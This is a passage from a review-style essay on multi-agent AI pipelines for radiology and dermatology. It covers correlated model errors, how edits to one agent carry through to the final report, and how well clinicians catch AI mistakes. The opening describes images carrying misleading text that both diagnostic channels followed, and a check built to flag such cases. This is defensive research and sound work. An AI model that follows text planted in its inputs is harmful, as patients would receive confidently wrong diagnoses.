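Paul and colleagues then built a check that flags a case if the channels disagree or if certain image statistics are unusual in ways that added text can cause. The system reruns the reasoning model on each flagged case without the retrieved cases. If the new answer is stable, it replaces the old one; otherwise the system declines to answer.

In the full-image order, the check reduced confidently wrong answers from 38% to 16%, and the system still answered 82% of cases. In the crop-first order, the rate fell only from 44% to 40%, with 88% of cases answered. Declining more cases hardly helped the crop-first system. When each system answered only 70% of cases, 36% of the crop-first system's answers were confidently wrong, compared with 11% of the full-image system's.

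The check necessarily flagged every case in which only one channel was wrong, but it flagged only 11% of those in which both were wrong, always because of the image statistics. Overall, it detected 61% of faulty cases in the full-image order and 37% in the crop-first order, slightly more than comparing answers alone could detect at best. A program for finding text in images caught 87% of the joint failures in the crop-first order. Such a program is a useful defence against misleading text, but it would not detect a lesion that both channels had misjudged.

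Such lesions seem to be common. On unaltered images, which contain no misleading text, the system's answers were wrong about 23% of the time, but the check flagged only 7% to 8% of cases. Since the check flags every disagreement, both channels must have been wrong in at least 15% of cases. The reasoning model may have copied some of these errors from the retrieved cases, and some lesions are probably hard to classify from a photograph.

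### Making the checks more independent

Paul and colleagues suggest two ways around the ceiling but tested neither. One is to compare specific diagnoses instead of "cancer" and "not cancer". Their datasets contain six diagnoses, so two wrong channels could give different ones, which would show that at least one is wrong. Similarly, in an X-ray report, the agents could record the side and size of an effusion as well as its presence.

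How much finer labels help depends on how often wrong answers coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on general multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. If the dermatology channels behaved similarly, finer labels would raise the crop-first ceiling from 0.29 to about 0.57 (1 − 0.6 × 0.71). The gain would be smaller if a misleading image pointed both channels to one particular diagnosis. Finer labels would also cause more false alarms, because the channels could disagree about the exact diagnosis while both were right that the lesion was not cancer.

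They also suggest using evidence from outside the image, such as a record of where the image came from or an earlier review by a person. For the woman with the blurred costophrenic angle, an ultrasound could show whether there was fluid without relying on the X-ray. The evidence should go to a separate check, because if every agent receives the same clinical note, the note becomes another shared input, like the report that Farajiamiri and colleagues gave to all 34 models.

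#### Different models

Using different models is the remedy with the most evidence, although most of the tests were done outside image reporting. The theoretical case comes from the software research. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that developing programs by deliberately different methods reduces the chance that several fail at once. But different models are not enough. The two channels in the dermatology system already ran on different models, and both followed the text.

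*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three copies of one model with a panel of three models from different companies, all diagnosing written cases. On a set of rare diseases, Gemini-2.5-Pro alone had the right diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 56.4% of cases, compared with 51.9% for three copies of it and 61.4% for the mixed panel. On a second set of 165 difficult cases, the mixed panel's first choice was right in 36.4%, compared with 35.8% for the best panel of copies, a difference of one case. The mixed panel also lost some correct diagnoses that the best single model had found, when the other two agents agreed on something else.

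In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) compared the errors of six models on 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They measured how far each pair's errors coincided, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always failing together). The values ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 and averaged 0.46, so some pairs were nearly independent and others nearly redundant.

Requiring more of the six models to agree reduced invented findings but increased missed ones. When Wang and Li accepted any finding that at least one model mentioned, the rate of invented findings was 32.9% and the rate of missed findings was 12.4%. When they required three models to mention it, invented findings fell to 5.4% but missed findings rose to 53.0%. Their headline reduction of about 84% in invented findings is relative to the first rule, which is a very weak baseline.

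The 12.4% is also a limit of the same kind as *R*\*, because no vote can recover a finding that every model missed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general rule that a system that chooses among its models' answers cannot be right more often than 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Measuring the models in pairs can underestimate *β*. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2%, whereas their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that some questions are too hard for every model, like the hardest inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's account.

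Recent commercial systems still share errors on medical images. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, nearly all with X-rays or scans. All seven failed on 11 cases, compared with about six expected if systems with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Doctors chose the cases because they expected them to mislead AI systems, so shared failures are probably less common in routine work.

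A designer therefore needs to know, for each finding, which models fail on different cases. Among the 432 X-rays showing a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detected none, MedGemma-4B detected 38% and Lingshu-7B detected 67%. Adding HuatuoGPT to a system built on Qwen would still leave all of these cases undetected, even though the two models come from different developers.

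## Correcting one agent and what changes downstream

When every agent makes the same mistake, the correction has to come from outside the system. A radiologist could edit the finished report, or correct what one agent passes to the next and let the later agents continue. Designers often count this ability to intervene partway as an advantage of splitting the task. Yi and colleagues list controllability among the benefits of their five-agent X-ray pipeline, but they never changed an agent's output to see how the final report would change.

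### What controllability means

Suppose a pipeline has written a report. Someone then replaces one intermediate output with an edited version and reruns the later agents. The pipeline is controllable at that point if the new report contains the intended change and otherwise keeps the same content. A researcher would therefore measure two things:

- the share of intended changes that appear in the new report
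- the share of other findings that change, beyond those that change when the pipeline simply runs twice on the same input

The plain rerun is necessary because a language model may add or drop a finding by chance.

A controllable pipeline does not always produce a better report. If a doctor wrongly adds a nodule to the caption and the nodule appears in the report, the pipeline has responded exactly as intended and the report is worse. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure that also takes the truth into account. They study classifiers in which a user can replace the model's value for a named concept, such as oedema. They define intervenability as the average fall in prediction error that results:

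intervenability = mean of [*L*(*ŷ*, *y*) − *L*(*ŷ*′, *y*)]

Here *y* is the true answer, *ŷ* and *ŷ*′ are the predictions before and after the edit, and *L* is a penalty for wrong predictions. An edit that lowers the penalty from 0.7 to 0.3 contributes 0.4, and one that raises it contributes a negative amount.

Experiments by Laguna and colleagues on MIMIC-CXR show that a model can be accurate and interpretable without being controllable. The classifiers decided whether an X-ray was abnormal, and 13 labels such as oedema and fracture served as concepts. One model translated the activations of an already trained network into concept values and classified the X-ray from those values alone, so a doctor could see what it relied on. Its AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.789 for the original network. But replacing its concept values with the true ones helped only slightly, made no difference or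 made its answers worse. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the predicted values may also carry other information about the image, which is lost when they are replaced.

Editing the original network's activations to match the true concepts didn't help either. Such edits did help after Laguna and colleagues trained the network to respond to them, and its AUROC without edits also rose, to 0.808. In these tests, readable concepts alone were not enough to make the network controllable; it also needed this training.

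### The argument in four premises

The argument that controllability helps patients depends on four premises:

1. The error shows in some intermediate output.
2. Someone recognises it before a doctor acts on the report.
3. Correcting it changes the final report as intended and leaves the rest alone.
4. Mistaken corrections do not undo the gain.

Some errors are visible in the intermediate texts, such as the misplaced opacity in EviAgent's log. Whether clinicians notice them depends on the clinicians as much as on the system. The experiments below mainly test what happens after someone has made an edit.

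A simple calculation shows how the premises interact. Let *p* be the share of reports with an error, *s* the share of those errors that show in an intermediate output, and *d* the share of visible errors that a reviewer recognises and corrects. Let *m* be the share of sound reports in which the reviewer "corrects" something that was right, and *c* the share of edits that reach the final report. The share of reports with an error then falls by

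*c* × [*p* × *s* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *m*]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports contain an error, 80% of those errors are visible, and the reviewer corrects half of the visible ones, making 80 useful edits. Suppose the reviewer also makes a mistaken edit in 5% of the 800 error-free reports, which adds 40 harmful edits. If 70% of both kinds of edit reach the final report, the pipeline corrects 56 reports and introduces errors into 28, compared with 80 and 40 if every edit gets through.

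So a pipeline that follows edits more reliably increases both the benefit and the harm. If the reviewer made mistaken edits in more than 10% of sound reports, the harm would exceed the benefit at any value of *c*. The calculation assumes that later agents follow good and bad edits equally often. An agent that can check the image might accept more of the good ones, but an agent that works from text alone has much less information for judging them.

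### Whether an edit carries through

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested how often a medical model changes its answer to match an edit to its written reasoning. They used MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, the model behind Yi and colleagues' vision agent. Each model answered questions about radiology images and explained its reasoning. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the explanation, such as which side a finding was on or whether it was present, and recorded the answer the edited text implied. An edit counted as successful only if the medical model's new answer matched the implied one.

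The table gives the success rates on closed questions, most of them yes-or-no, for edits that should have changed the answer.

| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence in its prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As the beginning of its own response | 73.5% | 61.6% |

A handoff between agents is more like the upper row, because the next agent receives the text as input. Edits supplied as input failed in two thirds of LLaVA-Med's cases and 44% of MedGemma's. Rewording the text without changing its clinical content altered only 1.7% and 2.8% of answers, respectively, so the successful edits worked because they changed the clinical content.

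LLaVA-Med also followed fewer edits when the prompt presented the edited text as its "own earlier finding", with the share falling from 34.3% to 16.0%. Attributing the text to a senior radiologist or a medical student made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med, but MedGemma gave more weight to the senior radiologist. Both models were least likely to follow edits to left and right, which is a concern for X-ray reports.

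These rates may underestimate how often a doctor's correction would succeed. If the original reasoning was right, then the edit made it wrong, so a model that checked the image and kept its answer was behaving well. The experiment also ended with a short answer, so it can't show how an edit affects the other findings in a report.

Alam and colleagues also did not test whether correcting concepts in their classifier changed the written report. They corrected only cases the classifier had got wrong, where an edit could not make a right answer wrong.

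Agreement between an intermediate text and the final report is weaker evidence that the text shapes the report than editing the text and checking whether the report changes. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a single model that inspects regions of a chest X-ray and writes down its reasoning before the report. The reasoning fully supported 95.8% of 597 claims in the reports. This is encouraging, but the model has access to the image throughout, so it might repeat a claim even after someone had corrected the reasoning.

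### Correcting a retrieved draft

A chest CT system offers the most complete test of corrections in a medical reporting pipeline, although the corrections come from an image model and not a doctor. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation*, start with a report on another patient, as Yi and colleagues do, but then check it against the new scan:

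1. The image model retrieves the old report that best matches the scan, and this becomes the draft.
2. A small language model asks the image model up to 12 questions about which findings are present and up to 12 about details such as location.
3. An editing agent, Claude Opus 5.5, uses the answers to replace, delete or insert individual sentences. A program leaves every other sentence exactly as it was.

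Wang and colleagues scored 18 abnormalities in 3,039 scans. They also calculated what the score would be if the image model's answers replaced the corresponding labels in the draft, with no rewriting.

| Version | F1 for abnormalities |
|---|---|
| Retrieved draft | 0.534 |
| Draft labels replaced directly by the image model's answers | 0.610 |
| Report after sentence edits | 0.596 |

About four fifths of the possible gain reached the written report. The remaining loss is small (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points) but unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may come from the program that extracts labels from the finished text, since the direct replacement didn't need that step. A different editor, GPT-6.1-sol, produced almost the same result (0.595).

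Mistaken corrections were a risk because the image model was right only a third of the time when it reported fluid around the heart, although it was right 84% of the time about fluid around the lungs. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the question-asking agent with a reward for questions that corrected a false statement in the draft and a penalty for those that would overturn a true one. Precision rose from 0.479 in the drafts to 0.532 in the edited reports, and recall rose from 0.438 to 0.557, so the useful corrections outweighed the mistaken ones. The training contributed little to this. Before the editing step, the same agent scored 0.602 without the training and 0.610 with it.

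Corrections are more likely to survive in this design because the evidence comes from the patient's own scan and no later agent rewrites the edited text. Restricting the editor to individual sentences protects the rest of the report, but it can leave related sentences inconsistent. If the editor deleted an effusion from the findings but missed it in the impression, the two sections would contradict each other.

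### Hints during a simulated consultation

In their text-only simulation of medical consultations, Liu and colleagues tested interventions during a diagnosis instead of after it. The doctor agent talks to a patient agent for ten turns and may then consult a specialist agent for up to five. After every turn, the doctor agent gives its best diagnosis, and a program computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of that diagnosis and the previous one. A change from pneumonia to heart failure would normally give a lower similarity than a rewording of the same diagnosis.

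Liu and colleagues first ran all 214 cases without intervening. They defined a "fault point" as a turn with similarity in the lowest 10%, or below 0.5462. If a case had several fault points, they normally intervened at the one with the lowest similarity.

Many fault points came at the second or third turn, or at the eleventh, when the specialist joins. An agent with little information should change its mind at those times, so a fault point isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning. The main results also don't compare hints at fault points with the same hints at ordinary turns, so they can't show that fault points are the best places to intervene.

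At each chosen point, a program with access to the correct diagnosis suggested an area of medicine to consider. No person took part, although Liu and colleagues call this a human intervention. The experiment therefore assumes that someone has recognised the problem and knows the answer.

In the main test, specifying the right area raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, or to 60% when a reason was included. Specifying the wrong area lowered accuracy from 50% to 48%, with or without a reason. If there were 50 cases, the gains were three and five more correct diagnoses.

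Hints had larger effects in 25 cases that had fault points with both the patient and the specialist. Accuracy in these cases was 60% without a hint.

| Hint | With the patient | With the specialist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right area | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Right area and a reason | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong area | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong area and a reason | 32% | 48% | 36% |

Each case accounts for 4 percentage points of accuracy, so the best result is four more correct diagnoses than the baseline and the worst is seven fewer. Correct hints given in only one conversation barely improved accuracy, while wrong ones always lowered it. When correct hints were given in both conversations, adding a reason to them lowered accuracy from 76% to 60%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

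The results roughly indicate how reliable a human adviser would have to be. If a right hint raises accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *l*, advice helps on average only when the share of right hints exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). For hints without a reason in the main test, that threshold is 2/(6 + 2), or 25%. For hints in both conversations in the 25 cases, it is 20/(16 + 20), or 56%. For hints during the patient interview alone, no share would be high enough, because right hints did not raise accuracy. The samples are too small to make these thresholds reliable, but they suggest that bad advice can do more harm when the diagnosis is unstable.

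Hints, even correct ones, tended to make the doctor agent settle on a diagnosis earlier, and it sometimes skipped the specialist. This did no harm when the hint was right, but it removed a chance to discover other problems.

The abstract reports more favourable results, with gains of up to 40% and losses of up to 6%, but the largest loss in the tables is 28 points, from 60% to 32%. A loss of 6 points appears in a separate test of hints that imitated human biases, where overconfident advice reduced accuracy from 50% to 44%.

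The gain of 40 seems to depend on a baseline of 19%. One table gives this baseline for 25 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 25 makes 19%. Four out of 21 does, to the nearest percent, and Liu and colleagues selected a group of 21 cases because the agent's diagnosis was far from the right one. Even wrong hints raised accuracy in that group, to between 29% and 33%. The agent had failed in most of those cases without help, so almost any disturbance was more likely to fix an answer than to spoil one.

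### Choosing which agent to correct

In a pipeline, the agent whose output looks worst may only be passing on an earlier fault. REPA, the method Yu and colleagues developed to predict how errors spread, can also help to find the source. It compares each agent's performance with a normal run and subtracts the part of the decline that earlier agents explain:

*r*ᵥ = Δ*h*ᵥ − Σ *w*ᵥᵤ Δ*h*ᵤ

Δ*h*ᵥ is the decline of agent *v*, Δ*h*ᵤ is the decline of an agent *u* that feeds into it, and *w*ᵥᵤ is how strongly *u*'s decline usually affects *v*. REPA sets negative results to zero and selects the agent with the highest value. For example, if a draft agent declines by 0.8, the refiner after it declines by 0.6, and the weight between them is 0.7, the refiner's own share is 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.04, so REPA selects the draft agent for repair.

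Yu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, the same non-medical questions as before. They disabled agents by making them return a placeholder, then let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions. Disabling agents reduced accuracy from 0.32 to 0.17. Restoring the agent REPA chose raised it to 0.31, more than restoring a random agent, the last agent or the one whose output had changed most.

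A placeholder is much easier to recognise than a false effusion reported in fluent prose. The method also needed a normal run of the same question for comparison, and a hospital wouldn't have an error-free run of a patient's case. The experiment supports looking for the source of a fault, but it doesn't provide a ready way to find that source in a new X-ray report.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the one agent that REPA selected. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in the same system without retrieval, and token use was only 16% higher. No one had planted an error in these runs, so the gain comes from added evidence rather than repair. Giving the documents to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and was less accurate, which suggests that the choice of agent mattered. Yu and colleagues did not test a randomly chosen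 agent in this experiment, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from REPA's choice.

### Correcting the false effusion

The effect of a correction depends on where it is made, as in the case of the invented patient with an enlarged heart. Four of the five reports retrieved for her describe a left pleural effusion, which she doesn't have. The draft and the key findings repeat it, and the caption doesn't mention the space around her lungs. Suppose a radiologist notices the mistake, corrects one text and reruns every agent after it.

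The effect of correcting one agent depends on what the synthesis agent receives, which Yi and colleagues describe in two ways. The table gives predictions for each version, not experimental results. The predictions are based on the connections between agents and assume that the agents add nothing of their own.

| What the radiologist corrects | Synthesis agent receives draft, key findings and caption | Synthesis agent receives old reports, key findings and caption |
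|---|---|---|
| Replaces the four old reports | Effusion disappears | Effusion disappears |
| Deletes it from the draft | Can return through the key findings | Can return through the old reports and key findings |
| Deletes it from the key findings | Can return through the draft | Can return through the old reports |
| Deletes it from both texts | Effusion disappears | Can return through the old reports |
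| Adds sharp costophrenic angles to the caption | Texts conflict; outcome uncertain | Texts conflict; outcome uncertain |
| Deletes it from the final report | Effusion disappears | Effusion disappears |

Correcting the draft is less effective than it looks because the refiner rereads the old reports. Four of them support the effusion, so the refiner can restore it without breaking its rule. Writing "no pleural effusion" in the draft would be better than deleting the sentence, because the refiner would at least see a contradiction. But the refiner is not instructed to trust the radiologist's sentence over the old reports, and nothing in the text marks that sentence as a correction.

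With the invented numbers from the earlier REPA illustration, correcting only the key findings would leave 0.24 of the 0.41 change in the final report. Correcting only the draft would leave about 0.10. In that second case, the old reports would still change the refiner's input by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the key findings by 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the synthesis agent would pass on 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.24 ≈ 0.10.

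Replacing the old reports stops the error at its source, but it is the least precise correction because the draft agent also takes wording and other findings from those reports. If they had led it to write a true sentence about wear in the patient's spine, that sentence could disappear along with the effusion. A designer could avoid some of these problems by storing the radiologist's correction as a fixed statement that every later agent must follow. This would make all corrections, including mistaken ones, more likely to survive.

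Deleting the sentence from the final report is simple and certain, because no later agent can restore it. The radiologist only has to check that the impression doesn't also mention the effusion. The radiologist could make the same edit just as easily in a single model's report, so the five-agent design offers no extra control over one false sentence. It may even add work if the radiologist has to read several intermediate texts to find the mistake.

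Intervening earlier is more useful when one mistake affects many sentences. If the search had matched the patient with people recovering from heart surgery, the draft might mention clips, wires and drains she doesn't have. Replacing the old reports could remove all these errors at once. Intervening earlier also helps when the same fault affects many patients. A hospital could remove misleading reports from the archive or replace a weak vision agent without retraining the rest of the system, whereas editing a finished report corrects only that report.

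None of these experiments compares how a pipeline and a single model that revises its own report respond to the same corrections. Researchers could measure how much control the split adds by running that comparison and counting the intended changes and side effects in both. Wang and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence editing would be a useful third condition, because the editor needs only a text and a list of observations and could work just as well on a single model's report.

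## How well clinicians catch errors the agents expose

The second premise of the argument for controllability is that someone will notice the errors the agents expose, since exposing an error doesn't help a patient otherwise. The evidence on this comes mainly from experiments in which doctors worked with a single model's diagnosis, explanation or draft.

### Three formats of explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked unaided. The others received GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning ending in a diagnosis.

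| Format | GPT-4 alone was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first entry) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

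Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. When shown the reasoning, radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses less often than those shown the ranked list, but as often as those shown a bare diagnosis. They also accepted correct diagnoses more often (91% to 94% of the time, against 81% to 90%), and GPT-4 was right on one more case in this format. The reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. However, that comparison leaves out the cases where format could matter most, and a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped, but probably more by making radiologists trust good advice than by helping them detect errors.

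One reason may be that the wrong reasoning always matched the wrong diagnosis, so the text contained no contradiction. A radiologist could find the error only by checking the image. The same would be true if a pipeline's draft and key findings both reported an effusion that isn't there.

GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists. When they departed from its advice, they did more harm than good overall.

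### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

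Studies that don't record a doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's advice can overstate the bias, because the doctor may make the same mistake as the AI independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations where physicians could see the AI's suggestion with ones where it was hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the repeated errors in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment may also have been independent of the advice.

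Automation bias can also coexist with a large net benefit. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of the 499 cases where it differed from theirs. AI support corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The AI was usually right when it disagreed with clinicians, so their tendency to accept its advice improved their accuracy overall. When they rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time.

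### Experts who gave up a correct judgment

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, reports that the diagnostic accuracy of high-performing clinicians fell by almost 50% with AI support. It cites a 2024 comment by Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler on an experiment reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used an AI system that classifies a skin lesion as a melanoma or a harmless mole and explains its answer in terms that dermatologists use. Doctors diagnosed the same lesions without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with its answer and explanation, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

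*Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to the comment, gives the full counts for 109 doctors. The table compares the doctors' unaided diagnoses with those they made after seeing the AI's answer and explanation.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI's answer | Cases | Doctor wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 160 (45%) |
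| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 131 (87%) |

Doctors changed a correct diagnosis in 44% of cases when the AI disagreed with it, compared with only 7% when the AI agreed. A second reading alone therefore produces some changes, but the AI's disagreement very probably caused most of the reversals in the cases where it disagreed.

The second and third rows show that when doctor and AI disagreed, the doctor's final answer was wrong about 44% of the time, whether the doctor or the AI had been right. This is only a little better than tossing a coin. Always siding with the AI would have given the wrong answer in 29% of the disagreements.

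AI support still reduced total errors from 509 to 413 in 1,508 cases, but the doctors' accuracy fell from 49% to 34% on the lesions the AI got wrong.

For the 15 best doctors, wrong diagnoses rose from 26 to 38 out of 205. This 46% increase is presumably the source of the "almost 50%" figure. Their accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. Part of that drop may be regression to the mean, since doctors picked for a high score on about 14 lesions each were probably a little lucky the first time. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because these doctors abandoned 12 of the 26 correct diagnoses that the AI disagreed with and only 8 of the 153 that it agreed with.

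Doctors often kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, and explanations made little difference. In the 359 cases where the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, 170 diagnoses stayed wrong with the plain AI answer and 160 with the explanation. Chanda and colleagues found that explanations significantly raised doctors' confidence and their trust in the system, which would be a drawback when the system is wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over plain AI.

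### Editing drafts

Editing a draft report is closer to reviewing a pipeline's output. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard normal template or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 produced the drafts from the original reports and was instructed to insert one to three errors into half of them.

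Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. Final reports contained an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors with templates and 0.27 with drafts, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only about 11 errors in 29 reports and 8 in 30, far too few to rule out a harmful effect. Acosta and colleagues also don't report how many of the planted errors the readers removed, which would be the most relevant figure here. Their software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, which would draw attention to an invented effusion but not to a nodule that the draft had left out.

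*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported a larger time saving but did not test whether the finished reports were correct. Radiologists reported that interpreting a CT scan and writing the report took 13 minutes on average with an AI draft they could edit, and 26 minutes without one.

Errors are harder to find in good drafts partly because they are rarer. Radiologists who assessed the drafts in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found 97.4% of sentences free of errors, compared with 97.7% in the original reports. A reviewer of these drafts would read about 38 sentences for each faulty one. Less experienced readers may be the most likely to stop looking for errors. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) tracked readers' eyes as they reported chest X-rays with and without text filled in by an AI. Novices gained most from the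 AI but also relied more on the template for guidance, which the researchers suggest could encourage automation bias.

### Physicians overseeing AMIE

Google's AMIE, a conversational system that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses, provides the most detailed test of a physician supervising several agents, though the test involves only text and no image reading. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one agent interviews the patient and another removes any individual medical advice from its replies. A third writes a clinical note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees the transcript, note and message side by side, edits them and decides whether to send the message.

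Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, and 20 experienced primary care physicians served as overseers. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after the overseers edited them. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 scenarios and reduced it in 13. In 26 scenarios (43.3%), the raters judged that the overseeing physician had not edited the message appropriately.

This result is less damning than it looks because AMIE's leading diagnosis was already right in 81.7% of scenarios, which left more room to worsen a diagnosis than to improve one. In addition, the overseeing physicians had no training in the task, and they and the raters may have had different clinical settings in mind. Vedadi and colleagues also found that the physicians consistently corrected statements AMIE had made up.

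A physician could detect an invented symptom just by comparing the note with the transcript beside it, but to correct the diagnosis, they had to reason better than AMIE from the same transcript. Similarly, if a pipeline shows its intermediate texts, clinicians should find it easy to notice that a finding has no source in the caption, but much harder to notice that the caption is wrong.

Oversight took about 40% less physician time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study. It was still tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long, and many edits only shortened them.

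AMIE has since interviewed real patients in a primary care clinic, with people supervising in real time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This result is encouraging for the system, but it does not measure how well supervisors catch errors.

### Reading the agents' own outputs

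No published study appears to compare the number of errors found by doctors who see a multi-agent trace with the number found by doctors who see only the final report. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which used text-only discussions of rare diseases. Twelve participants with clinical backgrounds, eight of them aged 25 or younger, each worked on one case with a plain transcript of the agents' debate and another with a structured display. The display showed which agent had used which piece of patient data and listed the agents' disagreements.

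On a seven-point scale, participants rated the display higher than the raw log for following how the agents' opinions changed (6.17 against 3.75) and for identifying conflicts (5.58 against 3.25). They also found it less mentally demanding. They rated their own performance the same with both, at 4.67. Kuai and colleagues did not score the diagnoses, so the experiment shows that a raw log is hard to use, but not that a better display leads to fewer mistakes.

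Outside medicine, researchers have measured directly how well people find errors, with mixed results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged whether a model's reasoning was correct. They were right 73.5% of the time with plain step-by-step text and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps. They located the faulty step 66.1% of the time with the text and 85.2% with the graph.

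*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks on the web. Twelve people used a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the existing log, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

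The two results may differ because the evidence of the errors was in different places. A careful reader can find a faulty step in an argument because the step is written out. The web agent's errors often involved something it had not looked at, such as a part of a page it never scrolled to, and a log of its actions doesn't contain that information. Most errors in an X-ray pipeline are like the web agent's, because the evidence against them is in the image.

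### The cost of reading

If a radiologist reports 100 chest X-rays a day and needs 20 seconds to read one agent's output, reading only the final reports takes about 33 minutes a day. Reading five outputs per X-ray takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

The 20-second figure is invented and could well be too low for some outputs. In the five-agent pipeline, the retrieval agent's output alone is five old reports. Radiologists in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* took between 109 and 193 seconds per report to search the text for mistakes.

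Reading the extra outputs would easily cancel the time that AI drafts save. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, describes a study in which AI drafts cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. To keep any of that 14.4-second saving, a radiologist would have to read the four additional outputs in less than 3.6 seconds each on average.

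The value of the additional reading depends on how common errors are. In the assessment of drafts mentioned above, 12.3% of the AI-written reports contained a faulty sentence, which would be about 12 of the 100. Even if it exposed all of them, the reading would take 11 minutes per faulty report, and some of the faults would be trivial.

### Reading only what is flagged

A program could flag doubtful or disputed steps, such as those where the agents disagreed before any discussion, so that the radiologist needs to open the intermediate outputs only for those cases. Half of the participants in Kuai and colleagues' study said that marked conflicts drew their attention to ambiguous or unusual findings.

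Suppose the flags pick out 60% of the 12 faulty reports and wrongly pick out 10% of the 88 sound ones. The radiologist then opens about 16 cases, and the additional reading falls from 134 minutes to 21, which makes the idea practical.

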